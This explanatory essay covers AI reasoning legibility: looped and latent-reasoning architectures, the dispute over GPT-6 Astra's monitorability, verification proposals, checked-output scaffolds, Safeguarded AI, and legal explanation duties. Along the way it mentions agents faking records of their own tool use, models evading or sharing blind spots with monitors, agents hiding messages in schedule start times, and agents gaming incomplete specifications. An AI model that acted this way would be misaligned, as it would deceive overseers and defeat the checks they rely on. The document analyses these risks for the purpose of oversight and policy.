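Developers can replace written reasoning with any of several designs. One is Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. The model switches between ordinary text and latent reasoning, in which it feeds its final activations straight back to its first layer. Training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with latent ones. On a small model, Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic puzzles while using far fewer steps, but it did worse on grade-school mathematics.

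A looped transformer still outputs every token but does more computation for each one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with published weights. It passes data through the same 22 layers twice before outputting each token. This takes about as much computation as a model with 44 separate layers, but the model stores only half as many layer weights.

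Looping therefore mainly saves memory. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, is the fairest test of whether it also saves computing power. The study compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computing power per token, number of weights and memory for earlier text. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less computing power in training to reach the same loss. A developer who kept the ordinary design would therefore need about 7 to 22 per cent more.

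Kahn gives a much larger saving, writing that studies have shown looped models matching standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, which would mean a tax of 100 to 900 per cent. He doesn't name the studies, and Raschka reports nothing close to those figures. They may describe savings in weights instead, since going through the same layers twice halves the number of layer weights, and going through them ten times cuts it by 90 per cent. In the two-developer model, both developers stay legible under SMELT's figures but would go opaque under Kahn's.

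Kahn also writes, incorrectly, that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Looping adds computation before each token, and the model can still write a chain of thought.

The third design changes what happens between tokens. An ordinary transformer sends only the token back to its first layer. If the model has 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits of information. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the token but also feed back the final activations, h, combined with the token's own list of numbers, e:

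next input = (W₁ × h) ⊙ σ(W₂ × e)

W₁ and W₂ are sets of weights, σ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If the activations give (2, −1) and the token gives (0.9, 0.1), the next input is (1.8, −0.1). The token thus controls how much of each entry of the unwritten information passes through.

The feedback adds less than 1 per cent to the compute needed to generate a token. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights and report that they match or approach ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. But training takes more compute per batch, because some batches of text have to go through the model two or three times. In one run, 75 per cent of batches went through once, 22 per cent twice and 3 per cent three times, an average of 1.28. If that mix produced the reported gain, a developer who stayed with the ordinary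 design would need about 17 per cent more training compute for similar performance, rather than 50 per cent more.

Wang and colleagues correctly point out that their design does not change how the total depth of computation grows with the length of the text. But an inspector cares about how long a chain of computation can run without being written out as text. In a 1,000-token answer, the longest such chain is one pass through the layers in an ordinary model and 1,000 passes in theirs, because information can bypass every token. The answer would still look like normal text, so a reader would have no sign that anything was missing.

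A developer can also add the new feedback during just the last part of training, to a model that began as an ordinary transformer. A regulator who approved a design before training would therefore have to check that nobody changed it later.

In these studies, avoiding opaque designs meant giving up gains of roughly 7 to 22 per cent. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the gains might grow or disappear at larger scales. For now, the incentive to use opaque designs seems real but modest.

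### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used a technique that would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. The article, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself; the worry was that developers might take the technique further. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a claim from the same reporting that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed it.

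Many safety researchers were alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He thought Astra probably still depended on written reasoning, but feared that later models would reason almost entirely in activations.

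Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Some critics softened their views. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but now wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed.

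The reply makes sense because depth matters more for monitoring than how a developer achieves it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that sends data through its middle two layers three times. The data go through eight layers of processing, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, and nobody had objected when developers added layers.

However, OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn "a factor of two" into a number. The statement also describes only how OpenAI runs Astra now. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* sets out Greenblatt's objection that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked three questions:

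1. Could OpenAI run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little more training, and get better performance?
2. Is Astra's ability to reason without writing, or to evade a monitor, far above the trend?
3. Does the design make it much more natural to add a lot of depth to future models?

Such a dial is possible. Raschka describes a 2025 model with 3.5 billion weights whose designers varied the number of loops at random during training, so that whoever ran it could choose 8, 32 or 64. It stopped improving on a test of everyday common sense after about eight loops, but benefited from more in mathematics and coding. More loops may not be worthwhile, however, as Nanbeige's designers found that a third pass improved their model too little to justify the extra computation. It is unclear whether Astra resembles either model. About a week after Astra's release, Raschka noted that OpenAI had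 not officially confirmed that the model used looping, though he thought it highly likely.

On the second question, there is some evidence of a jump. The AI Security Institute estimates Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, well above the 5 to 9 minutes that *Astra is hard to monitor* gives as the range expected from the model's general ability. Outsiders can't check whether familiar test problems inflated the estimate, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version that answers without reasoning.

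The third question depends on costs that only developers of very large models can measure. It matters because a fairly small increase in depth might be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked some records of their own tool use. According to the post on Astra's architecture, twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough for a model to plan a robust deception of this kind without writing anything down, but 10 or 20 times might be. These are guesses, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

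OpenAI's disclosures since then leave most of this open. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, doesn't discuss the model's architecture. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that the card doesn't specify the limit. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence and not to changes in architecture, and Pachocki's essay doesn't list architecture among the causes either.

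In November, Inc. Russia described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that linked the decline to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. This summary is second-hand and doesn't show how much each cause contributed. If it is accurate, OpenAI's statements in September were too confident.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had been raising concerns that the company might be giving its models a new capacity to conceal their thinking. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but the case may make other employees more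 cautious about talking to outside evaluators.

### Agreements and disclosure

The people arguing over Astra had already agreed on a lot. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Pachocki and researchers from Redwood co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with Korbak, Balesni and others. The paper asked developers to make measurements but did not make anyone responsible for checking them.

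Checking matters because an agreement can collapse if developers can't see whether their rivals are keeping it. In the two-developer model with a 100 per cent tax, a developer who secretly goes opaque earns an extra $14 million a year until its rival notices and does the same. After that, it earns $6 million a year less than it would have under the agreement. If the rival notices after three years, the developer has gained $42 million, which it loses over the next seven years. If the rival notices after three months, the developer loses its gain over the next seven months. A false rumour of cheating could also end the agreement, as Pachocki feared.

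In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic rules and international agreements. Which is necessary depends on how the tax compares with the benefit to society. They sketch ways to verify each kind and recommend that governments prepare for verification before they need it. Domestic rules can change the payoffs directly. In the model, a fine of more than $14 million a year for going opaque would keep both developers legible even with a 100 per cent tax.

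The lead author also has doubts. He guesses that companies would probably adopt opaque reasoning anyway if it were more than about three times as efficient. When he informally asked safety researchers how large the efficiency gain would be by the time AI matches people at most work, their median estimate was tenfold. The gains measured so far are far smaller, which is an argument for reaching an agreement now, while companies would give up little efficiency by keeping to it.

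He still leans towards preserving chains of thought but sees a real risk that this will backfire. Reinforcement learning might make the text unreadable even in an ordinary transformer, in which case developers would have given up efficient designs for nothing. Astra's decline makes this more plausible, if OpenAI is right that architecture was not the cause. An agreement could also let less careful developers overtake those who kept to it.

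The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, has already adopted some weaker norms. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. Read literally, the second norm applies only when keeping the chain of thought sacrifices nothing, though the brief gives an example of a developer turning down a slight gain in capability to avoid much less legible reasoning. The brief also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it doesn't name anyone to check whether members follow them, so a company could adopt looping and still claim to have respected the norm.

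Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared nine days after Pachocki's reply at most and is much more specific. It asks companies to do three things:

- **Report depth.** Outside evaluators would verify the opaque serial depth of all the company's general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes.
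- **Share evidence on monitorability.** Outsiders would see the full results about every six months and run their own tests, including some in which they train a model to evade its monitor.
- **Publish a policy.** Each company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that they are safe, and how it trades monitorability against performance.

Evaluators could do their work without seeing the secret architecture by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements, which is why the dismissals at OpenAI matter here. Redwood suggests publishing the greatest depth among models in non-trivial use. That figure would not directly reveal unused capacity for greater depth, so evaluators should also ask how deep each model could run after a little more training.

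Low depth doesn't rule out hidden communication. Redwood notes that agents that share some of their stored activations may be able to exchange unreadable information with only a small increase in depth. It suggests that companies also disclose how their agents communicate, and proposes comparing how much a new design improves answers without a chain of thought with how much it improves the model overall. An unusually large improvement without a chain of thought would be a warning sign even if the company kept the design secret.

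At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Davies and Bearman proposed indicators that would detect a decline in monitorability from any cause, including one that depth doesn't measure. Outsiders with access to the raw reasoning could check the developer's figures.

Such access can be less useful than it sounds. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In one simulation, a newer version of Astra used as a monitor missed 19 per cent of Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. The cause is unknown, but models from the same family may share blind spots, so a regulator should insist on choosing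 the monitor.

| Proposal | Who verifies it | Does it bind developers abroad? | Does it cover models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Whoever the companies appoint | Only those that join | Only if the agreement includes them |
| Domestic rules | A regulator | Usually only when they sell in that country | Only if the law includes them |
| International agreement | Inspectors that governments accept | Only in countries that join | Only if the agreement includes them |
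| Frontier Model Forum's norms | Nobody | No | In principle, since they concern the choice of design |
| Redwood Research's reports | Outside evaluators | No | Yes, if they are near the frontier |
| Davies and Bearman's indicators | Outsiders with access to the reasoning | No | Only if developers choose to report on them |

A legibility requirement is less vulnerable to foreign competition than readers might infer from this table. Because it governs deployment, a country can apply it to every system its hospitals or courts want to use, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer could still sell opaque systems elsewhere and spend the profits on better ones, but it could not undercut legible systems in the regulated market by selling opaque ones there.

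The requirement is much weaker for models that companies never sell. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased systems far more advanced than their public ones, and that people at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. A strict rule on sales would give them more reason to do so, because a company could use an opaque model for its research and sell a legible product that results. To cover such models, a government would have to regulate their use inside the company, or at least require reports like Redwood's.

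## Legible structures around opaque components

A developer who can't make a powerful model legible may still be able to make the system around it legible with a scaffold, which is ordinary, readable software that connects and constrains calls to a model. One kind of scaffold splits a task into small steps and makes models pass readable text from one step to the next. Another accepts an opaque model's output, such as a proof or a program, only if it passes a simple checker. The most ambitious kind adds a written model of the environment in which the AI will act, so a verifier can work out whether an action would break a stated safety limit.

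A chemical plant is a better test of these designs than the hospital, because engineers can write down most of what makes a plant dangerous.

### Small steps with readable interfaces

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, proposes building "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people can state in advance. Conjecture wants a chess program, for example, to play well for the same reasons that people do, which AlphaZero does not. Conjecture later described building AI component by component, with language models trained for specific, predictable tasks and used sparingly. It withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much capability the method gives up.

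Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, proposes "open agencies" in place of single opaque agents. He divides work into roles partly "because we want legible solutions", in a passage that Bullock quotes. In a chemical plant, an open agency might work like this:

1. Several models propose production schedules for the week.
2. Other models estimate the cost, output and hazards of each schedule.
3. The plant manager reads the estimates and chooses a schedule.
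4. Further models carry out parts of it, each with a fixed budget and deadline.
5. Separate models compare the results with the plan.

The manager can read every message between the roles, but the models that write them are as opaque as before. Her protection comes largely from having several models. If three reviewing models each miss one hazard in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one hazard in 125. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may all miss the same one in five.

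Paul Christiano, whose group ARC Evals tested language models for dangerous abilities, gave a more general argument in 2023. He compared one large model doing a job by itself with readable software that reaches the same level of ability by splitting the job among calls to smaller models that communicate in text. He thought the split system was safer, since more of its planning would happen where people can read it. The Gemma 3 figures for opaque serial depth fit this reasoning. They are lower for smaller models, so a scaffold that got the same work out of a small model would leave less room for unwritten reasoning.

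The argument depends on comparing systems of equal ability. A developer who puts the same scaffold around the largest model gets a more capable system whose main component is no easier to read.

A commenter on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* doubted that developers would build agents this way, and expected more end-to-end reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, which would move the planning inside the model. That forecast has held up fairly well, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily and GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did. But agents still act through commands and messages that people can read, so part of the structure Christiano hoped for remains.

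### Outputs that a program can check

A small program can check a proof, even though finding the proof may take an enormous opaque model. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes each step precisely enough for a short trusted core, called the kernel, to confirm that it follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Prover-verifier games, which train a model to convince a weaker model, don't give the same assurance, because the weaker model can make mistakes.

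The same method works for software. Suppose an AI agent writes a function that takes two 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, so testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover every pair. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programmer and researcher David Dalrymple adds that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for a model to exploit than feedback from tests, because the model must prove its code correct for all cases.

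On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, a mix of checked and unchecked work in 372 groups of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

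Lean rejects a proof broken by a sign error, so such errors survive mainly in work that nobody has formalised. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. A rule that accepted only checked results would hold back the remaining 58 per cent until someone formalised them, a delay that would do little harm in mathematics.

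A valid Lean proof can still leave readers confused about what it proves. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless here, but a similar one could be dangerous in a plant if the safety engineer read and approved one description of a schedule while the checker passed a file that didn't match it.

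OpenAI's process for producing such papers allows this kind of slip. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company explaining that, for ten results it announced in August, people and the model first wrote up the arguments and the model then formalised them. Someone has to compare the written and formal versions, because Lean can't do that.

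Checking an output also does not give anyone understanding. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A proof, like other checkable outputs, would therefore not satisfy a legibility requirement by itself. But if the output is a program that then runs without the model, the program is the deployed system, and an inspector can judge its legibility directly.

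### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A proof about a computer program can stop at the edge of the computer, but a proof that a plant is safe has to include the plant. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs with three parts around the AI system:

- The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are unacceptable.
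- The verifier produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

The guarantee may be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. When engineers are unsure of a quantity, the paper recommends overestimating the danger where feasible, for example by assuming that a reaction gives off more heat than anyone has measured.

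The guarantee can be no better than the world model:

chance of an accident ≤ chance of an accident if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a verifier limits the first chance to one in a million a year, but the plant's chemists think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they missed a reaction. The overall limit is then about one in a thousand, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

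Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a more sweeping proposal in 2023, that people should run powerful AI only with a proof that it meets human-written requirements. A neural network would first learn a task. Other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. Special chips could block any program that lacked a proof.

This would remove the opaque component, but only for knowledge that can be written as provable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the extraction step a form of capability reduction for this reason. It gives the example of a physicist who could program a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the way she recognises her mother. A rule that required provable code would therefore exclude software that recognises faces.

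### Scheduling a chemical plant

Suppose an opaque AI agent schedules batches of one product in a plant where all the tanks share a coolant. All the figures are invented. Each batch gives off at most 300 kW of heat in its first hour and 100 kW in its second, and the cooling equipment can remove 500 kW. The coolant starts at 20 °C, and the specification requires it to stay below 30 °C because hotter coolant might let a reaction run out of control.

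The plant has to finish three batches. The agent proposes starting two at nine o'clock and the third at ten. A cautious checker might reject any plan that ever produces more than 500 kW of heat. This plan produces 600 kW in the first hour, so the agent would have to start the batches an hour apart.

| Hour beginning | Heat from the fast plan | Heat from the spaced-out plan |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 600 kW | 300 kW |
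| 10:00 | 500 kW | 400 kW |
| 11:00 | 100 kW | 400 kW |
| 12:00 | Finished | 100 kW |

The spaced-out plan takes four hours instead of three. A more detailed world model can recover that hour by including the temperature of the coolant. If 50 kilowatt-hours of excess heat warm the coolant by one degree, its temperature after each hour is

new temperature = old temperature + (heat − 500) / 50

The equipment slows down to stop the coolant from falling below 20 °C. In the fast plan, the coolant warms to 22 °C in the first hour and stays there in the second. This is well below the limit, so the better checker accepts the plan. Even if each batch gave off 10 per cent more heat than expected, the coolant would reach only 24.2 °C. But the safety argument now also depends on the figure of 50 kilowatt-hours, which somebody has to measure correctly.

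For a single schedule, the verifier only has to do this arithmetic. If the agent can start batches at any moment, the verifier has to cover every situation the agent might meet. It can do so with a certificate, a small mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Here the certificate could be a formula for the highest temperature the coolant could still reach, given its present temperature and the batches already running. If that figure starts below 30 and the scaffold blocks any action that would raise it to 30, the coolant will never reach 30. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the research programme's plan discussed below, aims to have AI search for such certificates in much more complicated systems while the checker stays small and trusted.

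The world model can still be wrong. Suppose an impurity doubles the heat from the two nine o'clock batches to 1,200 kW, so that the coolant would reach 34 °C by ten. Ammann describes systems that pair the main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller. At 9:15 the monitor would read 23.5 °C where the model predicted 20.5 °C. The backup could then stop feeding chemicals into the tanks. This would work if the heat falls quickly once the feed stops.

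An inspector could divide up the plant's safety claims like this:

| Safety claim | What it depends on | Can she read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any accepted schedule keeps the predicted temperature below 30 °C | The checker | Yes |
| Batches give off no more heat than the model assumes | Laboratory measurements | Yes, though they may be wrong |
| A coolant below 30 °C prevents a runaway reaction | The specification | Yes, though the limit may be wrong |
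| The backup stops the feed in time | A short program and tests of the valves | Yes |
| Each tank holds the product named in the schedule | Barcodes, or a neural network that reads camera images | Only with barcodes |
| The agent won't cause a hazard that the specification omits | The agent | No |

The row about the tanks is easy to overlook. If the checker gets its facts from a neural network, or from the agent itself, even a fully legible check can miss the opaque component's mistakes.

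### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. The programme grew out of Dalrymple's work. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under his online name, davidad, he says he still considers it an example of the "open agency architecture" he had sketched earlier.

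The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann, this was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine British teams would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

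ARIA has since dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, though he remains an adviser.

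One of ARIA's reasons was that general-purpose models improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so he thought they would soon acquire the abilities that the specialised AI was meant to supply. Another was that developers made very capable models openly available, although the programme had hoped to offer a safer alternative to releasing dangerous models through an ordinary chat service. These reasons have little to do with any failure of the mathematics. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This reflects the competitive pressure that also threatens a legibility requirement.

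Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because engineers can describe a program far more exactly than a chemical reaction. But success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model of a chemical plant. Ammann lists industrial process control only as a possible later application.

### Objections to relying on the structure

Critics of Drexler's model doubt that splitting a system up makes it safer. They argue that either the parts are too weak to do anything important, or one of them is intelligent enough to bring back the whole problem of making AI behave as intended. A scaffold with readable interfaces can indeed leave all the planning opaque, as it does when its only step is to ask one model for a complete schedule.

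Supporters of open agencies reply that they assume the parts won't collude, not that the parts are weak. They think collusion would be fragile if designers arranged the roles sensibly. That is an empirical claim about opaque models, so a regulator shouldn't accept it based on a diagram of the roles.

The objection has less force against a checked output. An inspector could test it by replacing the plant's agent with a program that proposes schedules at random. If safety really comes from the checker, the plant will make far less money but the coolant will still stay below 30 °C. If the random program causes accidents, the plant had been relying on the agent's good sense. (She should run the test in simulation.)

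An agent can also hide messages in the outputs an interface allows. Suppose the agent schedules 20 batches a day and can start each one at any of eight minutes without affecting output. Each choice can carry three bits, so one day's schedule could hide a 60-bit message to another agent, or about 12 letters. The schedule would still pass the checker, because every start time is safe. Rounding all start times to the nearest quarter of an hour would close this channel but slightly reduce output. Hidden messages are much harder to remove from free text, so an interface limited to numbers and fixed choices is safer than one that lets models exchange free text.

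The most serious objection is that the specification may leave something out. The plant's specification covers the coolant but not the tank that stores waste solvent. An agent rewarded for making more product might fill that tank to the brim, and the proof that it meets the specification would still hold. Better search makes this problem worse because a more capable agent is more likely to find whatever the engineers forgot.

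Ammann accepts that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, and wants better tools for people to examine these. The reply is reasonable, since an experienced engineer could notice that a specification lacks a line about the waste tank but could not notice the same gap in a neural network's weights. It is incomplete because somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people living near the plant may disagree with its owner.

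For these hybrids, a regulator could require legibility of every part on which a safety claim in the assurance case depends, and allow opacity elsewhere. The plant's scheduler would qualify with barcodes but not with the camera, unless separate evidence supported the camera. The hospital is harder because nobody can fully specify the right dose, so much of the safety case would still rest on the model.

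### The cost of splitting a task

Experiments on decomposition have found both large gains and large losses. In 2025, researchers at Google and MIT compared single AI agents with teams of agents, using the same tools and computing budget. On a financial task that divides easily into parallel parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The teams had to coordinate by exchanging messages, as a scaffold's components do, though the researchers were not testing legibility.

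Splitting can also stop errors from accumulating. The technology company Cognizant used language models to solve a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with rings on three pegs, that takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model chose one move, and the software asked again until one answer was far enough ahead in the votes. If a model is right with probability p and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing the right move (assuming independent votes and only one rival answer) is

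1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Without voting, a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of four votes for each move would give it a 99 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle. Cognizant's system made no errors, but the researchers had supplied the strategy. The experiment therefore shows that small steps help a model carry out a plan, but doesn't test whether they help it find one.

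A 2023 experiment at Anthropic measured the trade-off between legibility and accuracy more directly. A model broke questions into simpler ones, then answered each separately without seeing the original question. By the experiment's measures, the model's stated reasoning was more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought, but its answers were somewhat less accurate.

These results suggest that a legibility requirement should not call for splitting every task. Scheduling a plant resembles the planning task more than the financial one, since each batch limits when the others can start. Leaving the agent whole and checking its schedules would probably be better.

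Checking also takes work, mostly from the people who write the specification and the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers proved in 2009 that its code matches its specification. It runs about as fast as comparable unverified systems, but the proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or nearly a day of work for every two lines. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. The cybersecurity projects will help show how much of that work AI can take over, but people will still have to write, or at least understand, the specification.

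## Explanation duties in existing law

Courts and legislators required machines to be partly legible long before today's AI systems existed. The rules differ in what the operator must make understandable, who has to understand it, and who checks. A German court set the strictest of these rules, which applied to simple vote-counting computers.

### Voting machines in Germany

In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the German parliament, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper, guided by a small screen. The machine stored the votes only on a memory module. When voting ended, it added them up and could print the totals. A federal testing institute had examined samples, and the interior ministry had approved the machines. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's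 company secrets.

Two voters challenged the election, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* declared the use of these machines unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, so checking them must be a task for citizens. Anyone must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Those steps include recording each vote and working out the result.

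The machines failed on both. Suppose 500 people vote at one machine, 270 for party B and 230 for party A, and a faulty program moves 30 votes from B to A. The printout gives A 260 votes and B 240. Election workers can compare the total with the number of people who voted, but both are 500, so they would see no error. Reading the memory module again would reproduce the same wrong figures.

The government argued that its security measures made up for this, but the judges held that neither official testing nor seals on the machines could replace checks by citizens. Publishing the source code would not have been enough either, because only specialists can evaluate it, and they would do so long before anyone votes.

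Speed did not justify the machines either. The constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and officials usually had a preliminary one within hours even when counting by hand. The judges did accept that other constitutional interests can justify exceptions. Postal voting, for example, is harder for the public to observe, but it lets more people take part.

The judgment does not require readable software. A machine could print a paper record for the voter to check before she confirms her vote, or she could mark a paper ballot for a scanner to count. Officials could then count the paper by hand at a random sample of polling stations. If 5 per cent of the machines had miscounted, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time. The program could be completely opaque, because the safety of the result would depend on the paper, much as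 the chemical plant's safety depends on its checker.

The judges let the 2005 result stand, since nothing suggested that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with. They struck down only the detailed regulations and upheld the law that allows voting machines, so manufacturers could in principle have come back with a paper-based design. But according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, the 2005 election was the last Bundestag election with voting machines. The judgment probably wasn't the only reason this type of machine fell out of favour in Europe. EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* reports that the Netherlands had suspended electronic voting after hackers tampered with similar machines in 2006, and that Ireland had banned it.

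Supporters of a legibility requirement can cite this judgment for the principle that expert approval cannot replace understanding by the people affected. The judgment gives weaker support for accepting a high legibility tax. Using paper ballots delays election results by a few hours, whereas requiring a readable medical system might lose lives that an opaque one would save.

### Reasons for refusing credit

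American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give a rejected applicant the right to the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just reply that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and the lender need not explain how or why each factor counted against her.

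The commentary accepts two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
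|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 35 | 15 | 32 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 33 | 18 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 10 | 38 | 8 |

The first method gives late payments as the main reason, and the second gives the length of the applicant's credit history. Both answers comply with the regulation, even though anyone could read this scoring system in a minute. The notice gives the applicant true information about the decision, but not enough to predict the next decision.

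Neither method works directly on an opaque model, which doesn't award separate points for each factor. A lender might instead change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the model refuses anyone with either high debts or a recent default, and the applicant has both. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so this test identifies neither as a reason.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for an adverse credit decision. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. This came close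 to a legibility requirement for credit models, because a lender that couldn't explain its model couldn't lawfully use it. In a later circular, the bureau told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form if those weren't the real ones.

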